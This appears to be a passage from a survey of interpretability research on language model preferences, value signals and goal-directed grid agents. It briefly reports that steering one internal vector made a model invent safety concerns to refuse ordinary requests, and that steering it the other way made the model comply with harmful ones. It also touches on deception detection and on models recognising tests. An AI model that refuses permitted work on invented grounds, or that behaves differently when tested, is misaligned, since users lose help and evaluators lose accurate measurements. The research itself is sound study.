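Gilg and colleagues' three conditions for an evaluative representation can be used as tests. The signal has to predict the model's choices, including in new contexts. It also has to change when the model's evaluation changes, and steering along it has to alter the choice. Suppose the assistant is considering a coffee machine for the office, and the evaluator tells it that everyone there has switched to tea. A signal for the machine's price should stay the same, because the machine still costs 200 dollars, but an evaluative signal should fall.

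Even a signal that passes all three tests may not be necessary for the model's choices, since other signals might produce the same choices without it. To check, the evaluator would remove the signal and see whether the choices change.

### How a probe can mislead

Impressive predictions are easy to get by accident. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects the headline results of its own first version. Kirin gave a small language model two replies to the same request, one of which a person had preferred, and trained probes to pick the preferred reply from the model's activations. The probes were predicting people's preferences rather than the model's, but the same mistakes could affect a study of either.

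In the first version, a linear probe identified the preferred reply 84.5 per cent of the time. A larger network trained to read the same activations, which Kirin calls the evaluator, did so 95.2 per cent of the time. After Kirin added three controls, the probe's accuracy fell to about 61 per cent and the evaluator's to about 65 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

| Control | What happened without it | Effect |
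|---|---|---|
| Split the data by pair | Rows made from the same pair of replies appeared in both the training and test sets | The linear probe scored 84.5% |
| Score each pair in both orders | The evaluator had learned to favour the first reply, and the test always put the preferred reply first | The evaluator scored 94.9% in a rerun, but 19.2% with the replies swapped |
| Keep the end of the text | Cutting long conversations short removed the replies themselves, so 615 of 8,000 pairs became identical and counted as errors | A partly corrected linear probe scored four to five points too low |

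The main problem with the linear probe was a leak between training and test data. Kirin subtracted the activations for the rejected reply from those for the preferred one and used the difference, Δ, as one row of data. A second row contained −Δ, with the opposite label. When the first row was in the training set and the second in the test set, any weights w that made w·Δ positive also made w·(−Δ) negative, so the probe could get the second row right just by memorising the first.

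The corrected probe still beats simple rules such as choosing the longer reply, which picks the one people preferred only 51.8 per cent of the time. So the activations carry some information about human preferences, at least in the one small model family that Kirin tested.

Kirin also withdrew a claim about how the model stores that information. The first version had argued that preference exists only in the comparison between two replies, and isn't a property of each reply. A linear probe can't settle this, because for replies with activations a and b,

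w·(a − b) = w·a − w·b

The left side of the equation looks like a comparison, but the right side scores each reply separately and subtracts. A linear probe always gives each reply one number, however the network handles the replies, so part of what looks like a single internal quantity may come from the choice of probe. Kirin tried two nonlinear networks instead. One scored each reply separately and reached 64.9 per cent, while the other read both together and reached 65.6 per cent. These results are too close to settle whether the model itself scores each reply separately.

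### A preference vector in two models

Gilg and colleagues applied their three tests to two open models, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B. They took 6,000 tasks from five public collections, including real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They gave each model two tasks at a time, in random order, and the model chose one to complete. The researchers then fitted a utility for each task from many such choices, by the method that Mazeika and colleagues had used for outcomes.

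They then gave the model each task on its own, recorded its activations at the marker that ends the user's message, and trained a linear probe to predict the task's utility. They call the probe's weights the "preference vector". They used 4,000 tasks for training and 1,000 others for testing. The utilities of the test tasks came from a separate round of choices, which avoided the leak that had inflated the results of Kirin's probe.

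The predicted utilities correlated with the fitted ones at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic, such as mathematics or fiction, out of the training and predicted the utilities of its tasks, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

Gilg and colleagues tested whether the probe was only detecting what each task was about. They trained another probe on the output of a text encoder, a network that turns a passage into a list of numbers representing its content. This second probe predicted the utilities less well, and the gap widened for topics left out of the training. An earlier report from the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, used a simpler encoder, which reached 0.35 on new topics, compared with 0.82 for Gemma.

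The earlier report also trained a probe on Gemma from before it was trained to act as an assistant. That version can only continue text, and it isn't clear that it has preferences between tasks. Its activations still predicted the finished assistant's preferences, with a correlation of 0.63. A network can evidently carry information that predicts choices without using that information to make them, so the other two tests matter a great deal.

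### When the evaluation changes

Gilg and colleagues tested whether the signal follows the models' evaluations by changing the models' preferences while keeping the tasks the same. Given a prompt such as "you adore cheese", the models chose tasks about cheese more often, and the probe's scores for those tasks rose. Across many such prompts, the changes in score and in choice had a correlation of about 0.95 for the tasks the prompts targeted.

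A probe might pass that test by detecting that the prompt and the task both mention cheese. The researchers therefore also tested conflicting preferences. For example, they gave a mathematics problem about cheese to a model prompted to love mathematics and hate cheese. The prompt doesn't determine how the model will resolve the conflict, but the probe's output still correlated with the model's choices, at 0.86 and 0.88 in two versions of the experiment.

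One test used a prompt describing Damien Kross, a man who enjoys cruelty. The researchers took 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones on the same topics, added a compliant answer to each, and read the probe at the end of the answer. With Gemma as the ordinary assistant, harmful conversations scored an average of 4.52 points below harmless ones. With the cruel persona, they scored 1.15 points above. On the text-only baseline, harmful conversations scored lower in both cases, but the gap shrank from 3.23 points to 1.01.

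This reversal occurred only in Gemma, and only when the probe read the end of the answer. At the end of the user's request, the gap narrowed without reversing, and the same happened in Qwen at both positions. The prompt also affects the baseline, whose scores for true and false statements swapped when a prompt ordered the model to lie. The cheese experiments, which worked on both models, are therefore better evidence that the signal follows evaluation.

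### Pushing the signal and taking it away

For the steering test, Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector to Gemma's activations at the words describing one task and subtracted it at the words describing the other. At the greatest strength, 6 per cent of the activations' usual size, Gemma chose the task where the vector was added about 99 per cent of the time, and about 1 per cent of the time when they reversed the signs. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The researchers chose this range of strengths after seeing some of the results, but that could hardly have produced an effect this large.

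The project's earlier report found a shift of only about 17 percentage points from steering at the network's middle layer. Later experiments showed that the effect is strongest in earlier layers. An evaluator who stopped after the first attempt would have concluded that the signal hardly matters.

The vector affects whether the model complies with requests, as well as which of two tasks it chooses. Pushing it upwards throughout a conversation raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 per cent. Pushing it downwards made the model refuse ordinary requests and invent safety concerns to justify refusing.

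Qwen's probe predicted utilities better than Gemma's, but steering along the probe's direction changed Qwen's choices by at most about 6 percentage points in the main trial, and much larger pushes did little more. The trial used only ten pairs of tasks. Qwen also sends each token through only some of its components, and other researchers have found that steering in one direction has weaker effects on such networks. Even so, the evidence shows only that an evaluator can read Qwen's preferences from the signal, not that the signal controls them.

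Surprisingly, when Gilg and colleagues removed the signal from Gemma by deleting the preference vector's component from the activations at every token, 98 to 99 per cent of its choices stayed the same. Deleting a random direction changed more of them, as many as a quarter in some cases. The researchers' simplest explanation is that Gemma computes its choices across many directions, so this one isn't necessary. They also consider that one direction out of 5,376 may be too few to matter, but that wouldn't explain why deleting a random direction changed more choices.

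The researchers also found other directions that predict Gemma's preferences, but only the original one worked well on unfamiliar topics. They claim that such a vector exists, but not that it is unique. Of the three things "unified" can mean, their result supports a weak form of one, a single internal quantity. Gemma has a signal that can control its choices between tasks, but it may not normally depend on that signal. The result adds little to the case for a single ranking, because the researchers assumed one when they fitted the utilities.

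### One signal, several roles

A model could use the same internal signal for personas that want opposite things, such as a thrifty treasurer and a lavish host. Gilg and colleagues tested this in Gemma with six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker who avoids effort, and Damien Kross. They measured each persona's preferences separately, then tried to predict them with the probe trained on the ordinary assistant.

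The probe predicted the preferences of all six personas better than the assistant's own preferences did, which suggests that it doesn't simply track what the assistant likes. Damien Kross's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's but +0.24 with the probe's predictions. The positive sign matters more than the size, because a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in his preferences. But the sign is fragile, since the earlier report, with a somewhat different setup, found a correlation of −0.16 for a persona of the same name.

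Steering with the assistant's preference vector gave clearer results, moving the average chance of choosing the favoured task from about 5 to 95 per cent across the six personas. It could make the cruel persona choose harmless tasks, so the vector doesn't just make Gemma follow its persona more closely. In free writing, the same steering made the cruel persona crueller, while the ordinary assistant's rating for evil stayed at the bottom of the scale.

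The vector seems to represent something like "favourable to the character now speaking". This supports the idea that a model's personas share an internal quantity, but counts against their sharing a goal. Each probe's errors leaned towards the preferences of the persona it was trained on. If a single underlying agent were behind all the personas, as some people have suggested, probes trained on different personas might have picked up a common set of preferences, but the researchers found no clear sign of one.

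How much personas share may also depend on how a model acquires them. When the researchers trained a version of Qwen to be a sadist instead of prompting it, the assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe at +0.05 with the assistant's. But the assistant's probe beat the baseline for each of eleven characters trained into Llama 3.1 8B. Gilg and colleagues suggest that small models may compress several personas' preferences into a shared space, which larger models don't have to do. If so, the much larger commercial models might share even less, but the comparison rests on two models that differ in more than size.

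### "Good" and "true" on one axis

The preference probe also gave true statements higher scores than false ones, with averages 1.9 standard deviations apart on Gemma. It is not obvious why a signal about which tasks a model favours would do this, unless the model treats approving of something and agreeing with it in much the same way.

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, had already argued that it does. They asked Qwen2.5-14B, which is smaller and older than Gilg and colleagues' Qwen model, whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option". They used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the model's activations varied most. In a middle layer, this direction accounted for 26.3 per cent of the variation and correlated at 0.89 with the model's final decision. No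 other component's correlation was above 0.3.

Lu and colleagues then tested the direction on other kinds of judgment. Steering along it changed whether the model classed a news headline as positive or negative. It also changed choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". When the model judged simple facts, such as whether one letter comes before another in the alphabet, the statements' scores on this direction correlated at 0.995 with their scores on a direction derived from the facts themselves. They call it the Valence-Assent Axis because it covers both how good something is and whether the model agrees with it.

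Steering affected the model's written reasoning too. When the researchers pushed the model towards the false conclusion that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it explained that "i" comes before "h". They found similar effects in eight open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the effect on reasoning didn't fade in the larger ones. A model's written reasoning may therefore follow from a verdict it has already reached, although here the researchers had imposed the verdict.

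The correlation of 0.995 is only limited evidence that the directions are similar, because it compares the statements' scores and not the directions themselves. If the activations form two tight clusters, one for "right" and one for "wrong", almost any direction that separates them will rank the statements in nearly the same way, so two quite different directions could produce a correlation close to 1.

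A more basic limit is that the axis may represent assent more than goodness. Each of the judgments about values, headlines and facts calls for a verdict, and "support", "positive" and "right" are all forms of yes. The researchers varied the answer format, using different letters and a scale from 0 to 9, so the axis doesn't represent a preference for one particular token. An inverted question, like the one that separated harmfulness from refusal, could help to show whether it represents a good opinion of something or an affirmative reply.

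Lu and colleagues expect the axis to have little influence when a question doesn't require the model to take a stance, such as "3 + 8 = ?". Their result supports the claim that a single quantity underlies the model's verdicts, but it doesn't show that the same quantity determines its choices between actions, or that the model has one goal.

### When kinds of value get mixed up

If a model represents several kinds of value along one dimension, it might use that dimension to weigh them against each other. For example, an assistant choosing between a cheap supplier and an ethical one has to compare money with morals somehow. But the model might also represent them along the same dimension by mistake.

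Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether language models confuse moral, grammatical and economic value. They wrote 68 sentences that described good or bad deeds and contained varying numbers of grammatical errors. Another 68 sentences described a good or bad deed with an object of known price, such as a watch or a clock, in the background. People rated the first 68 for morality and for grammar, and the two ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05.

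| Model | Correlation between its moral and grammatical ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.46 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.33 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.08 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.07 |

The last four figures don't differ reliably from the human one. Among the others, Qwen scored two grammatically correct sentences for grammar on a scale from −10 to 10, giving −3.77 to one about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water.

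Morals affected price ratings more. When Qwen judged the objects alone, its ratings correlated at 0.78 with their real prices. When the objects appeared beside good or bad deeds, that correlation fell to 0.24, and the ratings correlated at 0.73 with the model's moral ratings. Morals also affected price ratings in Mistral, which had separated grammar from morals fairly well, but the effect was much smaller.

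Moral content distorted the ratings for grammar and price, but bad grammar and high prices hardly affected the moral ratings. If the models had used one overall number for every kind of good, we would expect all three ratings to be distorted.

Cho and colleagues then found a direction for morality in the activations and reversed each sentence's position along it. As expected, this made the models' moral judgments worse, but it improved their judgments of grammar and price, evidently because the moral signal had been interfering with these unrelated judgments. At the best layer, the correlation between Qwen's ratings and real prices rose from about 0.20 to 0.55.

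An AI office assistant whose signals for price and morality interfere with each other might undervalue a clock because the invoice also mentions a fraud. A probe could find that the two signals overlap, and an evaluator might take this as evidence that the model uses a common scale to weigh money against morals. The evaluator can test this by removing the overlap and checking the model's decisions, which should get worse if the model needs the overlap for weighing the two and better if the overlap is only interference.

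The models' activations already showed the overlap before any training to follow instructions, which fits the researchers' suspicion that it comes partly from the many uses of the word "good". The newer commercial models gave ratings without this confusion. Cho and colleagues point out that embedding models from OpenAI and Google, which turn text into lists of numbers, still mixed up some kinds of value. But the embedding models are separate networks from the ones that gave the ratings, so their results are weak evidence about what happens inside the rating models. The entanglement result supports none of the three senses of "unified", and it weakens any argument that infers a single decision-maker directly from a shared dimension.

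### A value signal that doesn't choose

The name researchers give a signal can also mislead. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked inside Qwen3-8B for a signal of whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed, which reinforcement learning researchers call "value". They used conversations in which an assistant has to edit paragraphs according to a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and is told only whether each attempt was right. The researchers compared the model's activations just before and just after the assistant satisfied the rule, using only attempts made once it had worked the rule out. They took the average difference as the value axis.

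The axis also worked outside the game. On competition mathematics, the signal fell just before the model wrote words like "Wait" and changed course. Raising the signal made the model less likely to backtrack, and lowering it made backtracking more likely. The signal was usually higher for correct code than for code with errors.

The researchers also trained 50 copies of the model to prefer particular words. The preferred word then had the highest signal among the options in 36 per cent of trials, up from 21 per cent. Oddly, copies that had to use their preferred word in the names in a program wrote fewer explanatory comments, as if the word had made them more confident in the code.

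Increasing this signal on an option in the user's text didn't make the model pick that option more often. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects the model's confidence in its own progress rather than how desirable an option is. However, when Gilg and colleagues intervened on the same part of the prompt in Gemma, they got almost complete control of its choices. A language model may therefore have one general signal for how well things are going and another for whether an option is worth choosing, although so far each finding comes from a different model.

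The axis supports a single internal quantity that governs persistence across mathematics and code. It doesn't support one that governs choice.

### The yellow banana

Researchers at Anthropic have evidence that a model can hold even simple factual knowledge in separate places. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self" - and that's not a bug* describes their finding that Claude uses one mechanism for the fact that bananas are yellow and another, unconnected one to confirm that the sentence "Bananas are yellow" is true. Claude could describe a banana correctly and still misjudge the sentence, because no central mechanism reconciles the two.

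Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, compares a model to a book in which pizza is the best food on page 5 and pasta is the best food on page 17. Nobody would ask which one the book believes, because a book has no beliefs. He thinks it is also a mistake to expect a language model to be coherent in the way a person is.

The finding is good evidence against the idea that Claude always draws on a single store of facts. It is weaker evidence about choice, since neither knowing a colour nor judging a sentence requires a preference. It is also compatible with the Valence-Assent Axis, which Lu and colleagues expect to matter only when the model has to give a verdict. Judging whether a sentence is true requires a verdict, while giving the colour of a banana doesn't.

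Batson's book comparison fits contradictory answers better than some other evidence. Unlike the pages of a book, which can't affect one another, a language model's layers combine information from all over the text. Several of Gemma's personas also responded to the same preference vector, even though their preferences conflicted.

### A shared workspace

Other work from Anthropic suggests that language models do bring some information together. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that these models have something that functions like the brain's "global workspace", an idea from a neuroscience theory of conscious access. Most of the brain's work is automatic, such as adjusting your posture as you read, but Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that you can describe,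 control and reason with a small part of it.

To look for an equivalent, the researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. The blog post *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures an activation's effect on the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts. This picks out the concepts that the model is ready to put into words, which the researchers collectively call the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache's commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), places the J-space in a band of the model's middle layers.

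The lens selects activations by their effect on what the model says, so it isn't surprising that the model can report what is in the J-space. The more interesting claim is that the model also uses the same concepts for deliberate reasoning and can apply them flexibly to different tasks. If so, facts that begin in separate mechanisms can be combined in one place, unlike facts on separate pages of a book.

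A workspace can make a price limit and a delivery date available throughout the model, but it doesn't determine how the assistant weighs them. The assistant could apply a checklist, add up points, or use a different rule for each task. The workspace result therefore doesn't directly support any of the three senses of "unified", though it describes a place where a single quantity could draw on many kinds of information. It also implies that most of the model's processing happens elsewhere, and some of its choices may too.

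An evaluator could connect these lines of work by finding the J-space and the preference vector in the same model. If most of the preference vector lay inside the J-space, the model might be able to report and reason about the signal that steers its choices. Otherwise, the model could choose consistently between tasks while basing its explanations on something other than that signal.

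## Internal maps and plans in a navigating agent

An agent's moves in a navigation task can be checked against correct answers, whereas a model's choice between two tasks usually cannot. If an agent has to reach a marked square in as few moves as possible, a standard algorithm can find the best moves from every position. An evaluator can then pick out the agent's wrong moves and search its activations for the reason.

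Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B as it navigated a grid. The prompt shows the whole grid as text, including the walls, the goal and the agent's position. The model reasons, chooses to move up, down, left or right, and then gets an updated grid. The model might take a wrong turn because it has a different objective, misunderstands the situation, or can't work out the right sequence of moves. According to the paper's lay summary, these failures can look very similar from the outside.

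### Comparing moves with the shortest route

The researchers used five grid sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six densities of walls, from an open room to a maze with no loops. They generated ten random grids for each combination and ran the agent ten times on each grid, for a total of 3,000 attempts. A move counts as optimal if it begins a shortest route to the goal.

The agent's moves were optimal 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. The figure was 100 per cent in open rooms and 66.6 per cent in mazes. We would expect these results from a system that pursues the goal with limited ability, but also from one that simply steps towards the goal whenever no wall is in the way, because that habit works perfectly in an open room and badly in a maze.

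The researchers then changed the grids without making them harder, by reflecting them, rotating them by 90 degrees, exchanging rows and columns, or swapping the start and the goal. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of these changes significantly changed the agent's results. The test could still miss some biases. A bias towards moving right, for example, might help on half of the original grids and hurt on the other half, so the average would stay the same after reflection.

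Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every attempt. When the researchers removed the door, the agent still picked up the now useless key in 17 per cent of attempts. It made few wrong moves on these grids, but 75 per cent of them were towards the key, compared with about half if wrong moves were random. On a third type of grid, with two equally short routes, the agent took the one with a useless key 67.3 per cent of the time.

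Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text that keys matter in games. The prompt may also contribute, since it explains how keys work and tells the agent to fetch the key first if a door blocks its path. Either way, the useless key seems to have influenced the agent's moves, so they appear to depend on more than the remaining distance to the goal.

### Decoding a map

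To find out what the model represents about the grid, the researchers recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason, and again just before it gave its answer. They trained a probe to predict from these activations and a square's coordinates whether that square is open or contains a wall, the goal or the agent. Applying the probe to every square produces a complete map.

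A linear probe identified only 39.1 per cent of the squares on 11-by-11 grids. A small neural network used as the probe identified 75.7 per cent, but a probe this flexible may compute some of the map itself instead of reading it from the agent. The decoded maps are blurred, and they usually mark the goal's true square as the goal but also mark several of its neighbours. If the evaluator keeps only the most likely square for the goal and for the agent, the average error is less than two squares even on the largest grids. The maps show walls much less clearly than the goal or the agent.

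Another probe predicted how many steps remained to the goal, with an average error of about three steps. The best probe accounted for only 47 per cent of the variation in remaining distance, which would be the natural candidate if a single internal quantity guided the agent.

After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of the decoded maps fell from about 75 to 60 per cent, while its next move became easier to decode. Arghal and colleagues trained a further network to predict the next ten moves all at once:

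| What the decoder has to get right | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| All of the next five moves | 7.3% | Lower | 0.1% |

Reasoning seems to shift the model's activations from encoding the layout and the longer route towards encoding the immediate step. But the activations may still contain some of the missing information in a form that the probes can't read. By the end of its reasoning, the model has almost always settled on a move, yet the decoder identified that move only two-thirds of the time.

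The five-move result is also weaker evidence of planning than it looks. Routes often contain straight runs, so a decoder that detected only the next direction and repeated it would do much better than random guessing. The agent chooses each move afresh from the current grid, so the decoder might be detecting features of the grid that will lead to the later moves, rather than a plan the model has already made.

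### A wrong turn that fits the decoded map

The main use of the decoded maps is to explain mistakes. Suppose that the agent (A) stands at the bottom of a wall, and that the probe puts the goal (G) on the wrong side of it:

```
True grid          Decoded map
■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■      ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■
■ · G ■ · · ■      ■ · · ■ G · ■
■ · · ■ · · ■      ■ · · ■ · · ■
■ · · ■ · · ■      ■ · · ■ · · ■
■ · · ■ · · ■      ■ · · ■ · · ■
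■ · · A · · ■      ■ · · A · · ■
■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■      ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■
```

The agent moves right. On the true grid, the shortest route is one step left and four up, so moving right lengthens the trip from five moves to seven. On the decoded map, right is the only optimal move. The simplest explanation is that the agent is trying to reach the goal but has a false belief about where it is. "Belief" here just means the information about the grid that guides the agent's moves.

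Now suppose the decoded map shows the goal in its true place, a useless key lies in the bottom right-hand corner, and the agent again moves right. A false belief about where the goal is no longer explains the move, so the evaluator should consider it more likely that the agent is heading for the key. Alternatively, the agent may have located the goal correctly but failed to work out the route.

Arghal and colleagues didn't apply their map probe to this second kind of case because the probe has no label for keys. The probe also learns to find the square that the prompt marks as the goal, which it could do even if the agent had a different goal. It can therefore provide evidence that the agent has a false belief, but the evaluator has to infer from the agent's moves that it has a different goal.

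On the ordinary grids, they compared every move with both maps:

| Grid | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 57.9 per cent of the agent's mistakes would have been optimal moves if the decoded map had been accurate. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from inaccurate or fuzzy representations of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

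A map with the goal in a random place would also fit some mistakes by luck. Two of the four directions usually lead towards any given square in an open room, and usually only one does in a maze, so a random map might fit about half of the mistakes in open rooms and a quarter in mazes. The decoded maps seem to do better than that, fitting from 88.4 per cent of mistakes on nearly open grids to 37.4 per cent in mazes, but a proper test would scramble the maps and repeat the comparison.

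A more serious problem is that the true grid predicts the agent's moves at least as well as the decoded map does. The published rates imply that, on the smallest grids, about nine moves in 100 were optimal only on the true grid and about one in 100 was optimal only on the decoded map. On the largest grids, both figures were about 13 in 100. If the agent acted on exactly the decoded map, no move should be optimal only on the true grid, except by luck.

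The researchers suggest that the probe's best guess discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps were consistent with more of the moves than the true grid was. But if a move counts as explained when it fits any candidate, adding candidates can raise the score but not lower it. The decoded map is therefore a rough and incomplete record of what the agent uses, and an evaluator can't rely on it to explain a particular mistake.

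### Does the decoded information cause the move?

A probe alone can't show that the model uses the decoded information, so Arghal and colleagues made pairs of small grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and in the best move. They copied activations from one grid into the model's processing of the other. Copying activations from a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 trials. Copying them from all layers at once could change it, but only at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the answer.

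This second result is less informative than it sounds, because replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is much like showing it a different grid, which we would expect to change the move. The researchers conclude that the relevant information is spread across layers. They leave the causal link between the decoded map and the move as an open problem.

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up involving some of the same researchers, studied GPT-OSS-20B on a fixed 9-by-9 grid with a key and a locked door. In three cases, the model walked into a wall although it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. The model may have failed to use information it had, so such a move need not reflect a false belief or a different goal. Three illustrative cases don't show how common this is.

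To measure this, Okcu and colleagues estimated from the agent's moves how much it valued each position, and combined these values with a decoded belief about the current state of the grid:

belief–action gap = expected value of the best move under that belief − expected value of the move made

The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the decoded belief had become less certain. The 0.467 figure is doubtful because the estimated values before reasoning predicted only 29.2 per cent of moves, barely more than guessing would. After reasoning, they predicted 45.2 per cent.

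The researchers also interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose a move. The average probability it gave to its eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of its reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. In the decisions where they also asked the model about the grid, its preferred move changed 682 times, but the correctness of its answers changed in only 14 of those cases. Corrections to the beliefs it reported therefore explain very few of its changes of move.

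Changing the written reasoning had a much larger effect than changing the activations. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched to it if it had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 0.7. It still switched in 62.5 per cent of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. Steering the activations towards a chosen move worked only 3.6 per cent of the time, no better than a random push of the same size. They note that the model may still use the information in those activations, since other edits might have worked.

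### Is the goal only in the observer's model?

The argument so far depends on there being a fact about what the agent's goal is. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measure of it shows only how well a formal model chosen by the observer fits the system.

On one definition, an agent is directed towards a goal to the extent that its decisions can be predicted by assuming it pursues that goal. Critics of this definition give the example of a mouse that always moves towards some cheese. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese at all, or to stop being hungry, and each goal predicts the same route. Whether the mouse counts as goal-directed also depends on the observer's choice of formal model. If every path leads the mouse to the same place, such as a black hole,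 wandering at random is indistinguishable from trying to get there.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't settle the matter, because different mechanisms can implement the same goal and a goal may depend partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse can learn to find cheese by searching for something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given their weights couldn't tell which task each network had learned. They accept that this failure may be due to their classifier. The experiment is weak evidence against the grid study, which examined the activations of one trained model, not the weights of many.

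Their point about descriptions does apply to the grid study, because "reach the goal square", "follow the user's instructions" and "finish the game" all predict the same moves on an ordinary grid. Arghal and colleagues chose the first description and calculated optimal moves from it. The decoded map can't show which description is right, since the goal square is in the same place under all three.

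The best reply is that a measurement can depend on an observer's choice and still be objective once that choice is made. The speed of a train depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but everyone who measures it from the platform will get the same answer. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, similarly argues that formal measures make the interpretation explicit and relative to a set of candidate goals. Researchers can then build situations in which those goals predict different moves, such as the grid with a useless key, and check whether the agent's moves fit "reach the goal by the shortest route" or "collect keys on the way".

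This reply works for predictions, but it doesn't show that the agent has a single goal inside it. Researchers can compare only the goals they have thought of, and they can always divide a goal into finer versions. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in appropriate settings.

### Why interpretation needs behaviour

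In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, the philosophers Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that researchers can't identify an internal state as a belief, desire or intention without observing how the system behaves in many contexts. A state counts as a belief partly because of what it does, such as guiding action and responding to evidence.

One of their examples is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept for a trial that a client is innocent without believing it. In court, the two states can produce the same statements and the same plans. To tell them apart, we would need to see what the lawyer does elsewhere, perhaps when deciding whether to lend the client money. A probe that works on one kind of text can't distinguish belief from acceptance, because both would carry the same information.

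They compare this with research on electric fish, which locate objects by sensing distortions in an electric field. Neuroscientists had studied the fish's responses to signals that covered the whole body. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that prey produced much narrower signals. Testing the fish with those signals revealed a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments would have missed.

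By this argument, the decoded position of the goal doesn't yet count as a belief, because the copying experiments haven't established that it guides the agent's moves. An evaluator would also want to know whether the model uses the same representation when it describes the grid, gives directions to someone else, or receives evidence that the map is wrong.

Defenders of probing can accept all of this and still deny that behaviour is enough. In the example with the wall, the move to the right fits both a false belief about the goal and an attraction to the key. Further tests might show which explanation is usually correct, but the activations could provide evidence about that particular move. Interventions also answer the philosophical objection, because they test the role of an internal state in behaviour. If an evaluator could move the decoded goal to the other side of the wall and the agent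 then turned the other way, the state would have the role that a belief must have. Friedman and Duede don't reject such work, but they think it contributes less to the explanation than observing behaviour does.

### From a grid to an assistant

The agent in the grid is easier to evaluate than a general assistant because the evaluator knows every relevant fact, can calculate the best move, and supplies the goal in the prompt. Very few of an assistant's tasks have a provably best action, so the evaluator would need tasks where people can at least agree on the best action given a particular belief and goal. To use a probe, the evaluator would also need labels for the facts that matter to each task, and evidence that the probe works on tasks it was not trained on.

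An assistant also has to act without seeing everything. Arghal and colleagues tried grids with hidden squares, but even the more capable GPT-5.1-Thinking walked towards dead ends that it had already seen. They dropped these grids because they couldn't tell whether such failures came from limited ability or a lack of goal-directedness. Their main results come from one model, with its reasoning effort set to low.

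A model's beliefs are harder to identify in conversation. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain that a prompt may change what a model treats as true, or may only lead it to play a character. The same false statement could be an honest error, a lie or part of a role. They recommend testing closely related prompts that alter what the model has reason to believe and measuring how its actions change, but they expect this to be only a partial solution.

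Suppose the office assistant is told to order the cheapest printer but orders from Crane, although Boyle charges less. A probe for prices, tested on suppliers that were not used to train it, reads 600 dollars for Boyle's printer when the true price is 400. The evaluator changes the activations until the probe reads 400 and runs the order again. If the assistant now chooses Boyle, and does not do so after an equally large random change, a false belief about the price is a good explanation. If it still chooses Crane, the edit may have missed the information the assistant uses, or the assistant may favour something else about Crane, such as its recycled materials. The evaluator can test for this preference by offering the same materials from another supplier at the same price.

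## Models that recognise tests, and audits with a known answer

The printer experiment assumes that the assistant treats the order as it would a real one. If the assistant notices that Arden, Boyle and Crane don't exist, it might compare their prices with unusual care, and the evaluator would learn only how it behaves when it recognises a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that it is being tested.

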